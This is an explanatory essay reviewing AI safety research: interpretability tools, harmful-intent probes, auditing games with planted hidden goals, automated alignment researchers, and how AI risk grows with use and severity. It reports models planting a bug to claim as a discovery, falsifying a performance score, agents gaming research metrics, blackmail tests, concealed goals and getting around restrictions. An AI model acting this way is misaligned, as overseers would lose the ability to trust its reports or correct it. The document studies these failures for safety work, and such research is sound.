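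Researchers also put the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations back into the model and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next word. Suppose the model's prediction error is normally 2, rises to 10 when the activations are set to zero, and is 2.4 with the reconstruction. The autoencoder has then recovered (10 − 2.4) ÷ (10 − 2), or 95%, of the lost performance. The score is this high partly because zeroing the activations does so much damage.

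Good scores on both reconstruction and sparsity don't guarantee readable features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time. It would do this by having a separate entry for every state the model could be in, without explaining any of them.

The loss can even favor bad features. In a good dictionary, both "pig" and "mammal" would be on for a text about pigs. But the penalty is lower if the dictionary has one feature for pigs and another for all mammals except pigs, because then only one of them is on. Anyone who relies on the "mammal" feature will miss texts about pigs. This problem is called feature absorption. A feature for words starting with S might work on 95% of them and fail on the other 5% for no obvious reason, and a monitor built on a feature for deception could have similar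 gaps.

### Better scores and worse features

SAEBench tests whether autoencoders that score better on the usual measures also perform better on other tests. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types, mostly on two small open models, and scored them on eight measures. In one test, a classifier meant to identify people's professions has also learned to rely on their gender. Researchers switch off a few features related to gender and check whether the classifier improves. In another, they try to make a model treat Paris as a city in Japan while still associating Parisians with speaking French.

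They found that gains on the usual measures did not reliably make the tools more useful. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, reconstructed activations worse than several rivals with the same number of active features. Yet they did best on five of the eight measures with the numbers of active features researchers normally use. A team that chose autoencoders only by reconstruction would have rejected them, much as a trial relying on laboratory measures would have rejected interferon gamma.

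Increasing the dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 features generally improved reconstruction and made individual features easier to describe. But for most types of dictionary, it also worsened feature absorption and made it harder to remove an unwanted concept by switching off a few features. A team could have reported progress on both of the popular scores while its tool got worse at separating concepts.

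The score for how easy features are to describe can also mislead, because it gives rarely active features as much weight as frequently active ones. A language model reads examples of text that activate a feature, writes a description, and uses it to predict which other texts will activate the feature. Researchers then average the accuracy over features. Suppose 96,000 features in a dictionary each respond to one particular pair of words, and another 4,000 are unreadable but do nearly all the reconstruction. The average would be high, although almost everything active at any moment would be unreadable. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describe a case like this and recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

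SAEBench's results fall far short of showing that sparse autoencoders are useful in practice. Simpler methods beat them on several of its tasks, and some of its measures only diagnose known defects. The advantage of Matryoshka autoencoders at removing unwanted concepts also disappeared in the smaller of the two main models.

The benchmark's own scores also need checking. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes two ways to check six of the benchmark's evaluations. One is to score the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds, since a gain smaller than the variation between runs may be due to chance. The other is to use an artificial model built from about 16,000 known features, which lets researchers calculate an autoencoder's true quality and compare it with its benchmark score. According to the paper, unreliable scores will lead researchers to pursue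 changes that only look better and overlook real improvements.

### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported a more practical test of sparse autoencoders. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, such as finding out whether a model is only pretending to be aligned, the tools should already make something new possible. The team chose to test them on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks.

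The rival method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. It learns the weights from labelled examples, so it is simple and takes little compute. The researchers expected it to do well on requests like those in its training data. They thought a detector built from a few meaningful features would do better on unfamiliar requests, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

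They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. The test set included jailbreaks the detectors had not seen and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to list synonyms for the words in a dangerous question. All the activations came from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model.

On the unfamiliar requests, the linear probe had a more than 99.9% chance of rating a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Detectors that used a single feature couldn't fit the training examples. Detectors that used about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

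Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the reconstruction instead of the original activations, it scored only 0.002 lower than the original probe on familiar requests but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar requests, it ordered roughly one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for the original probe. Reconstruction error weights all parts of the activations equally, so the autoencoder can lose information that a safety monitor needs even when the total error is small.

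The features did help expose a flaw in the training data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless training set contained questions. The team corrected this and other accidental differences before the comparison. These corrections also helped the linear probe, so the final scores somewhat understate the autoencoder's contribution.

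Smith and colleagues gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in them, though they did not call the tool useless. One failed task would be weak grounds for that decision. The linear probe left no room for improvement on this task, so an autoencoder could at best match it, and harmful intent may be too vague a concept for a few features to capture. But other teams had found similar results for other kinds of detection, for removing knowledge from models and for steering their behaviour. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that adding autoencoders to a set of simpler detection methods brought no consistent gain. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how researchers' promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong, simple method for comparison.

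### Finding what nobody was looking for

*Position* (2025), a paper subtitled "Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns", replies that these tests use sparse autoencoders for the wrong job. To detect harmful intent, researchers must already have the concept and examples of it, so a method trained directly on those examples has an advantage. A sparse autoencoder can propose concepts that nobody has supplied. An auditor might use one to look for unexpected causes of bias in a model, or a medical researcher to look for unknown predictors of a disease.

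The question marks are a small example of this, since nobody on the DeepMind team was looking for them. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods, such as looking at the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary linear probe, could also reveal accidental patterns in data. The DeepMind team thought it might have found its problem some other way, given more time. So the evidence supports the claim that autoencoders can discover things, but gives weaker support to the claim that they discover things other methods would miss.

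That is hard to test because nobody has a list of the unknown features to compare the results with. Auditing games avoid this problem by having one team hide a fault in a model for another team to find.

Another reply is that basic understanding may prove useful in ways nobody can foresee. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by the DeepMind team, argues that people can almost never say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will matter. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what others would do with their theories.

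This is a good argument for funding some research without a clear use, but it doesn't favour sparse autoencoders over other basic research. The comparison also leaves out the many theories that failed, since we remember Newton because his theory worked. A tool may succeed after a long wait for results, but repeated failures on tasks that its supporters expected it to help with should lower our estimate of its chances.

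### Judging methods by concrete tasks

By December 2025 the DeepMind team had turned this lesson into a general approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing problems that matter for safety, measuring progress on "proxy tasks", and developing more complicated methods only when simple ones such as prompting and probing fail. The podcaster Wiblin introduced an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the team, by saying that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". Nanda no longer sees a route to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

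Critics point out that the new tasks are proxies too. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the change but warns that Goodhart's law still applies. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and objects to judging interpretability by any chosen downstream measure.

The objection is right, but one kind of proxy is better than the other. A detector of harmful requests is fewer steps removed from harm than a squared reconstruction error is, and anyone can compare the detector with a simple alternative. If researchers tune their methods to one set of jailbreaks, testing on a new set can reveal it. The more serious problem is that the easiest tasks to score are those whose answers researchers already know. A field that worked only on such tasks would neglect discovery, where the case for sparse autoencoders is still strongest.

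### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic published work that might count as one of the promised later gains. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the Jacobian lens, which lists words that a model's internal activity makes it more likely to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final ÷ ∂h_ℓ

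where h_ℓ is the activity at that layer and h_final is the activity just before the model chooses a word. The derivative measures how much a small change in one affects the other. The researchers average it over 1,000 prompts and over current and later positions in the text, which removes effects peculiar to one context. Multiplying a model's activity by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words.

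When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results in an audit, the list included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", although the model didn't mention the results in its reply. The lens also helped clarify a blackmail test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and the model mentioned a test in its reasoning in 71% of them. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fictional" and "simulation", mentions dropped to 3% and the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs (about 7%). In most of the other runs, it still refused on ethical grounds.

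The lens would score very poorly if judged by reconstruction. The patterns it finds account for no more than about 10% of the variation in the model's activity beyond what random patterns explain. Most of the rest seems to concern routine processing, such as grammar and formatting, which an auditor may not need.

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to transcripts from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some software, so it planted one to report as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the list as the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before the model had written any word about deception. In another, "manipulation" appeared while the model falsified a performance score. These examples show that the lens can reveal something like intent, but not that it improved the audit, because the transcripts already contained the planted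 bug and the altered score.

The researchers then gave the lens to an automated auditor to judge 18 claims about what was happening inside the model in six transcripts. It did modestly better than an auditor with sparse autoencoders on four claims and worse on one. But the correct answers came from a third interpretability tool, which translates the model's internal activity into sentences, so the test measures agreement between tools. If the third tool made a mistake, an auditor that answered correctly would be marked wrong. Every auditor in the comparison had some tool, so the test doesn't show how well an auditor would do with the transcripts alone.

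In one experiment that did change a model, researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it to give good reflections. They did not train its behaviour on the tasks themselves. On tests without interruptions, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 when it reported on fabricated bugs, and from 0.38 to 0.05 when its instructions contained a hidden order to deceive users. When the researchers removed the directions for ethical words from the model's internal activity, the first score rose to 0.22 and the second to 0.23.

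If a developer used this training in a product and the honesty carried over to real use, that would be progress in itself. The idea came from the researchers' account of how the model reasons, which is some evidence that understanding a model can lead to better training. But to know how much this understanding helped, we would have to compare the method with ordinary honesty training that took the same effort.

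The lens can name only concepts that match a single word or fragment in the model's vocabulary, some of its lists make no sense, and it might miss well-practised misbehaviour entirely. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that it is enough for monitoring. Independent checks have begun. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes Nanda's replication of some of the findings on an open model.

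### Compared with other uses of the effort

Whether the gains in interpretability promoted safety depends on what the same researchers would otherwise have done.

Suppose a team could spend a year either building cheap monitors that are certain to prevent 4 units of harm later, or improving sparse autoencoders, which has a 5% chance of preventing 100. Improving the autoencoders has the higher expected value, 5 units against 4. If the chance is only 3%, its expected value drops to 3 units, and the monitors are the better choice. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why supporters and critics can both be reasonable. The decision depends on whether the chance is 3% or 5%, and nobody can reliably tell which before the work is done.

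The improvements in reconstruction alone probably did not raise expected safety. They often did not carry over to other measures, and the linear probes that beat the autoencoders at detecting harmful intent were already available. Smith and colleagues thought such probes could monitor advanced models cheaply. The work also relied on researchers from a small field. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that only 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on the pragmatic approach, so moving even ten people from one line of work to another would have made a noticeable difference.

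Sparse autoencoders as a whole are harder to judge. They helped researchers find faults in data, and Gurnee and colleagues used them to study which features their lens picks up. But the lens builds mainly on an older method of translating a model's activity into words, and it doesn't need a trained autoencoder. Its success is therefore weak evidence that the earlier work on reconstruction was useful. SAEBench and the DeepMind results may have done more for safety than many of the gains they examined, by giving researchers reason to move to more useful work.

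An audit would provide better evidence if auditors used an interpretability tool to find a fault that other methods had missed, someone confirmed the fault without the tool, and the developer fixed it or delayed the release. To look for such cases, a developer could give some auditors the tool and others only the transcripts, allow both groups equal time, and record which faults each group found and what changed in the model as a result.

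## Alignment auditing and automated safety research

In an auditing game, one team hides a flaw in a model, and auditors, who can be people or AI systems, try to find it. Because the team knows what the auditors should find, it is easier to compare auditors who have a tool with auditors who don't.

### Planting a flaw and looking for it

For a 2025 auditing game, Anthropic researchers including Samuel Marks trained a model to do whatever reward models rate highly and to keep this goal secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the goal. Games like this take a lot of work to set up, and a team can't play the same one again once it has learned the answer. Marks estimates that making this model took 8 to 12 months of full-time work for one person.

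AI agents can repeat an audit from scratch, because each new run starts without memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden goal in only 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If correct answers were always recognised, four independent agents would be enough to reach about the same rate, since the chance that at least one of them finds the goal is 1 − 0.87⁴, or 43%. So either the combined system overlooked some correct answers or its agents tended to make the same mistakes.

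The researchers also varied the agent's tools and found that interpretability tools and semantic search, a flexible way of searching the training data, were the key to winning. The search tool succeeded partly because of how the team had built the game. Some training documents stated the model's flaw more or less openly, so an auditor who found one understood most of the answer.

A second agent wrote tests for behaviours that a researcher had named. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. Anthropic says in its summary that 88% of the tests "measure what they're supposed to". That is too strong, because a test can distinguish two models by responding to something other than the named behaviour. A third agent held hundreds of probing conversations and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read its many transcripts. Anthropic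 also warns that it used the hidden-goal game both to develop the investigating agent and to score it.

### A score for auditing research

Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, proposed that auditing researchers measure progress by the agents' win rate on a standard set of games and build tools that raise it.

Marks contrasts alignment with other machine-learning research, such as making AI systems run faster, where engineers can measure speed and agree that more is better. Alignment researchers often struggle to define success, so they argue about which approaches work and defer to a few prominent people. For example, researchers who build tools for comparing two versions of a model might test them by checking whether the results look plausible. Marks proposes instead giving the tool to an auditing agent and checking whether it helps the agent find more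 flaws.

Marks qualified the proposal heavily, claiming only that win rate has the right "shape" for a progress metric. There was only one good game for open-ended audits, and the flaw auditors had to find in it was planted. He feared that researchers would develop tools that worked on planted flaws but much less well on real products. To reduce that risk, he suggested testing auditors on released models whose faults are now known, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it was too eager to please users. Researchers would also have to update the games as models and training methods changed.

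Richard Ngo objected strongly in the comments. He argued that great science replaces old concepts with new ones, and that no number lets us compare the two. Predicting which open problems in biology Darwin's theory would solve would have been about as hard as coming up with the theory. If physicists had picked a number to improve after Galileo, they would have missed most of their later progress, because they couldn't have known which number mattered. Ngo also thinks bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. He wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, rather than optimise a proxy someone else designed.

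Marks replied that he agreed about bad metrics, but he was proposing a particular metric rather than metrics in general, and Ngo hadn't said what was wrong with it. He also argued that researchers can show an insight is real by solving a problem nobody else can solve, as atomic physicists did in 1945. He thought Ngo's historical argument counted against naming any concrete problem in advance, even one without a score.

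Marks is right that Ngo's examples have little bearing on auditing games, but other commenters criticised this metric directly. Ryan Greenblatt found the proposal reasonable but worried that the test models would be too unlike the dangerous ones. Current models are bad at concealing secret aims, so auditors can often expose those aims with clever prompts. Greenblatt doesn't expect that to work on the systems that worry him most. If he is right, researchers who optimise for win rates could spend years improving tools that will fail on those systems.

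Fabien Roger thought most of the value was in building good test models. He expected a given tool to find a given flaw either nearly always or almost never, so a rise in score from 50% to 60% would matter less than a tool that obviously helped a lot. Marks agreed that the test models were the hard part, but he took intermediate scores more seriously.

### What a higher win rate is worth

Like other improvements in measurement, a higher win rate in auditing games can promote safety only indirectly, by helping developers find and fix real flaws. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 in 100 new models have a serious hidden flaw, auditors find half of these flaws, and developers fix 80% of the flaws they learn about. Audits then prevent 8 flawed releases per 100 models. If a new tool raises the share of flaws found to 60%, audits prevent 9.6. But if the tool helps only with flaws planted for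 the games, audits still prevent 8, even though the win rate has risen by 10 points.

Ngo's claim that great science consists of new concepts is about what constitutes scientific progress, and it could be true whether or not auditing tools reduce harm. His claim that bad metrics lead researchers astray and Marks's claim that a shared metric would show which projects deserve more investment are both about what promotes safety. On safety, they disagree about how a common win rate would affect what auditing researchers achieve, and nobody has measured that effect.

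One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* would hesitate to conclude from a passed audit that a new model was aligned, even if auditors had found the planted flaw every time. A model that is working against its auditors might exploit blind spots that the games don't cover. Another commenter distinguishes a metric that can guide research now from one that could measure the risk of a dangerous system once it exists. Win rate might guide research well and still be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

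### Tools that look good alone

AuditBench, which Marks helped to build, addresses the shortage of auditing games. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. The researchers planted each behaviour by training the model on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

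The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. This scoring is generous, because an auditor in a real case would have to work out which of the ten guesses to believe.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
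| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer. Petri is an open-source tool in which one AI model holds probing conversations with another. Honesty steering changes the model's internal activity and is meant to make its answers more honest.

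Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool without an agent by asking a language-model judge whether the tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that passed this test often failed to help the agent, sometimes because the agent didn't use them. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where it had that tool without the helper.

Other tools distracted the agent. Models under honesty steering often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. When the agent read the Petri summaries, it asked the model about a third as many questions of its own. Sometimes the agent had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model became wildly more enthusiastic as conversations went on, and the Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

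The results also justify Marks's worry about having only one game. He had suggested that the 2025 result might be the strongest evidence yet that interpretability was becoming useful for alignment. Across the 56 models, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average, although they raised detection of one model's bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. Three other tools found the same bias in 14 or 15 runs. Those three results seem to fit the all-or-nothing pattern Roger expected, but the sparse autoencoder result and many others don't.

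The results also strongly support Greenblatt's concern. The best tools worked by clever prompting, and their advantage came mostly from models trained on documents. Text completion succeeded on 86.6% of runs against document-trained models with the weaker concealment training and 82.6% with the stronger. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on models trained on conversations. Continuing raw text probably works so well on document-trained models because it resembles the documents that planted the flaw. On the hardest models, which combined conversation training with the stronger concealment training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse.

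Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of these models best resembles a future product with a real hidden flaw. They also point out that flaws planted by brief, narrow training may be easier to find than flaws that emerge gradually. So a rise in the average win rate could come entirely from the kinds of model that least resemble those auditors will face.

### Machines that raise a research score

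Once a field has a number to improve, AI agents can try to improve it themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model's judgements are the only labels for training a stronger one. This stands in for the problem of humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure is the performance gap recovered:

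PGR = (trained student − weak teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a PGR of 0.5 means the student reached 70%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and scored 0.23 at predicting which chat answers people prefer. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

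Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks, which involved judging solutions to mathematics and coding problems. The best method worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on code. They then used Anthropic's production training system to test a method that had previously scored 0.78, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the student. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they extracted the model's preferences poorly and that a better attempt might succeed. The method that scored 0.97 may also have done better. Still, this was the only test in production training, and the gain did not clearly carry over.

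The agents also found ways to cheat that the researchers hadn't predicted. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn the correct label. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored best. On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often right, so it didn't need the weak teacher. Some of these shortcuts also worked on the harder test questions the researchers had set aside, because those questions had the same patterns. Setting data aside protects against memorising, but it doesn't reveal flaws that the training and test data share.

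### Ten failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave agents a task closer to ordinary safety work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already shown that an agent could reduce failures such as sycophancy by retraining models. Chen and colleagues extended this approach to ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection, and tested much more carefully whether the fixes generalized.

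Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method had about 30 minutes on one high-end chip to train a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Methods were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use any test data, and a monitor read the code to enforce these rules.

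For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, which stops agents from winning by solving only the easiest benchmark. A method that closed 80%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 34%, compared with an ordinary average of 47%. If it made no improvement on one of them, its total would be zero.

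The researchers tested the results in several ways:

- They kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. The top method beat the original model on it for all ten failures.
- They ran Petri audits, for which an AI auditor invents new scenarios. The chosen methods did better than the original model in almost every comparison.
- They applied the methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and the improvements remained.

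When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the result didn't generalise. This suggests that the variety of benchmarks did much of the work.

The methods also had to preserve general capability, but the check for this was weak. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues explain that their samples were too small to detect drops of less than roughly 11 to 13 points. Any one of the drops could be chance, but if the methods did no damage and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The methods therefore probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

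For comparison, 28 researchers who had published on these problems contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

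Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck raised it, while the humans supplied only about four ideas per failure. If the scores of human and automated ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would still beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. The experiment therefore shows that agents can search very widely at low cost (about $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher), but it is much weaker evidence about who has better ideas.

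Cheating was rarer than in the weak-to-strong experiment. The researchers confirmed it for 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly reruns of the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

The test closest to production used Claude Sonnet 5 to retrain an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, the retrained model reached 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The researchers rejected any method that made the model more aware of tests or more likely to refuse harmless requests. But Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score itself, so the score wasn't an independent check as it was in the main experiment. The researchers also didn't test whether the gains would last through the long reinforcement learning on other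 tasks that commercial models undergo.

### When scores rise faster than anyone can check them

A PGR of 0.97 leaves almost no room for improvement on that test. The main open question is whether the method works in other settings, and the agents' speed is not evidence either way.

Suppose a human team raises a safety score by 2 points a month and half of each gain carries over to the product, so users get 1 point of real improvement. AI agents then raise the score by 20 points a month, but only 5% carries over. Users still get 1 point, although research appears ten times faster. The score now overstates the improvement by 19 points a month instead of 1, so a developer who relied on it would be much more likely to release a dangerous model.

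These numbers are invented, and the share that carries over needn't fall this far. Chen and colleagues found that Petri results improved as the benchmark scores rose, which is good evidence that a varied set of tests can keep agents improving safety rather than just scores. But there is reason to expect some decline, because agents try far more methods, which makes the top scorer more likely to have won through luck or a quirk of the test.

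*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from May 2026, adds that optimisation pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It also warns that agents built from the same model may make correlated errors, so agreement among five agents could be much weaker evidence than agreement among five people. The paper mainly concerns research that is hard to check, whereas Chen and colleagues chose failures with existing benchmarks. But it is also hard to check whether a benchmark gain carries over to real use, so the warning applies to their work as well.

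Automation also changes which contributions improve safety most. If agents can find a good fix for a known failure within hours, any one fix adds little, because another run would soon have found one as good. A test that reliably predicts behaviour in real use becomes more valuable, because it makes every later search more useful. Wen and colleagues similarly expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to shift from ideas and experiments to the design of evaluations.

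## Better-behaved models and total risk in 2026

Even a test that perfectly predicted a model's behaviour in real use would give only a failure rate. During 2026 Anthropic repeatedly announced that its newest model was its best behaved yet, while raising its estimate of the risk from its models. Both can be true, because people were giving the models more work and the models were becoming able to do more damage.

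### Use, rate and severity

For AI agents, the earlier formula for expected harm can be shortened to three factors:

expected harm per year = number of actions × harmful rate × severity

The harmful rate is the share of all actions that do harm, so it combines the failure rate with how often risky situations come up. Severity is the average harm per failure.

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a year, and 50 of those actions do harm, costing an average of $1,000 each. The company switches to a new model whose actions do harm one fifth as often. Because the new model is more reliable, the company gives it ten times as much work, including work on customers' accounts, where a harmful action costs an average of $3,000.

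| | Actions a year | Harmful actions per million | Average harm | Expected harm a year | Expected harm per action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 1 million | 50 | $1,000 | $50,000 | 5 cents |
| New model | 10 million | 10 | $3,000 | $300,000 | 3 cents |

Expected harm rises sixfold (10 × 3 ÷ 5). To keep it at $50,000, the harmful rate would have had to fall thirtyfold.

The new model is still better, because the old model would have caused $1.5 million of harm on the same ten million actions. The increase in harm from AI came from the company's decision to use AI for more, and riskier, work. Even that decision may have been good. If employees used to do the other nine million actions and caused an average of 4 cents of harm per action, the switch reduced the company's total harm from $410,000 to $300,000, even though harm from AI rose.

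The factors also affect one another, since people give AI systems more work and access when the rate of harmful behavior falls. If use doubles and severity grows by half each year, the rate has to fall by two thirds each year to keep expected harm level. After three years, it would have to be 1/27 of its starting value.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe how a model's mistakes can become more severe even if it makes no more of them than before. A chatbot that misreads a request gives a wrong answer, while an agent that makes the same mistake may delete data or change who has access to it. They also argue that a system that seems competent enough to earn routine trust may be more dangerous than one with obvious faults. Users see it work well day after day and rely on it more than the evidence justifies, because severe failures happen too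 rarely for them to learn otherwise. The paper offers a framework and no new measurements, so it doesn't show how common this is.

### Barak's argument and the replies to it

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), Boaz Barak argued that alignment was improving too slowly for the rising stakes. Barak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, drew the graphs from intuition, without data. In his view, as models become more capable, they also become better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. But they still cheat on tasks, say dishonest things and give in to determined attackers, so they are far from reliable enough for high-stakes work.

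He is more optimistic about scheming. Researchers haven't seen much of it, so they can use models to monitor other models, and alignment can keep improving even where people can no longer check all the work. He doesn't expect AI researchers to close the gap, because companies will keep deploying models in riskier settings while the research continues.

Some readers disputed that alignment was improving. One objected that Barak had confused the misalignment researchers detect with the misalignment that exists, and compared alignment tests to a crude balance from the 1600s. If a scrap of iron is too light to move the balance, we learn very little about the mass of an iron atom from the reading of zero. Another pointed out that developers work on any misbehaviour they can see until it goes away, so their models would look better aligned every year whether or not hidden faults remained.

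Barak replied that the gap between observed and actual alignment is limited, because tests and monitoring do catch problems. That seems right for common faults, which millions of users would notice. It is less reassuring about faults that appear only when a model has both a reason and an opportunity to cause serious harm.

A third reader asked about the scale of the graphs. Barak had put capability on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies it, whereas each step on an ordinary scale for alignment would only add a fixed amount. Barak accepted that something like a logarithmic scale would make sense for alignment too, because a tenfold rise in capability should come with an error rate divided by some factor. This matters a great deal for expected harm. Suppose the product of use and severity grows tenfold at each step, while the harmful rate falls from 5% to 4% to 3%. The rate improves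 steadily on an ordinary graph, but expected harm rises 8-fold at the first step and another 7.5-fold at the second.

Barak's flat line for scheming may also be misleading. One reader suggested that the frequency of scheming is the product of four factors: how often a model has misaligned goals, resists correction, evades safeguards, and reasons correctly about its strategic position. Suppose three of these factors rise from 10% to 50% and the fourth stays at 0.1%. Scheming then rises from one case in a million to one in 8,000, which a developer could easily miss. If the fourth factor also reaches 50%, scheming occurs in one case in 16. The warning doesn't depend on these exact factors, which Barak wasn't sure he accepted because by scheming he means the covert pursuit of goals unrelated to the model's instructions.

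thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, agrees with Barak that alignment techniques are improving and capabilities are improving faster. He adds that the lack of a disaster so far is only modest evidence of low risk. If the chance of a disaster were 1% in one year, 2% in the next and 4% in the year after, there would still be a 93% chance of three quiet years.

### Anthropic's scores and its risk ratings

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. It was the first model that could find large numbers of severe software vulnerabilities automatically, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

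In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it considered the model its best-aligned by a significant margin, but that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released (quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* repeats the analogy Anthropic used to explain this. A careful, experienced mountaineering guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because only the experienced guide can lead them up the most dangerous climbs.

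Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview gives more specific reasons. People used the model more autonomously than any earlier one, and its skill at software engineering and cybersecurity made it better at getting around restrictions. It also sometimes took worrying actions to overcome obstacles to a task. So Anthropic expected more use and more severe failures, even though it expected the model to misbehave less often.

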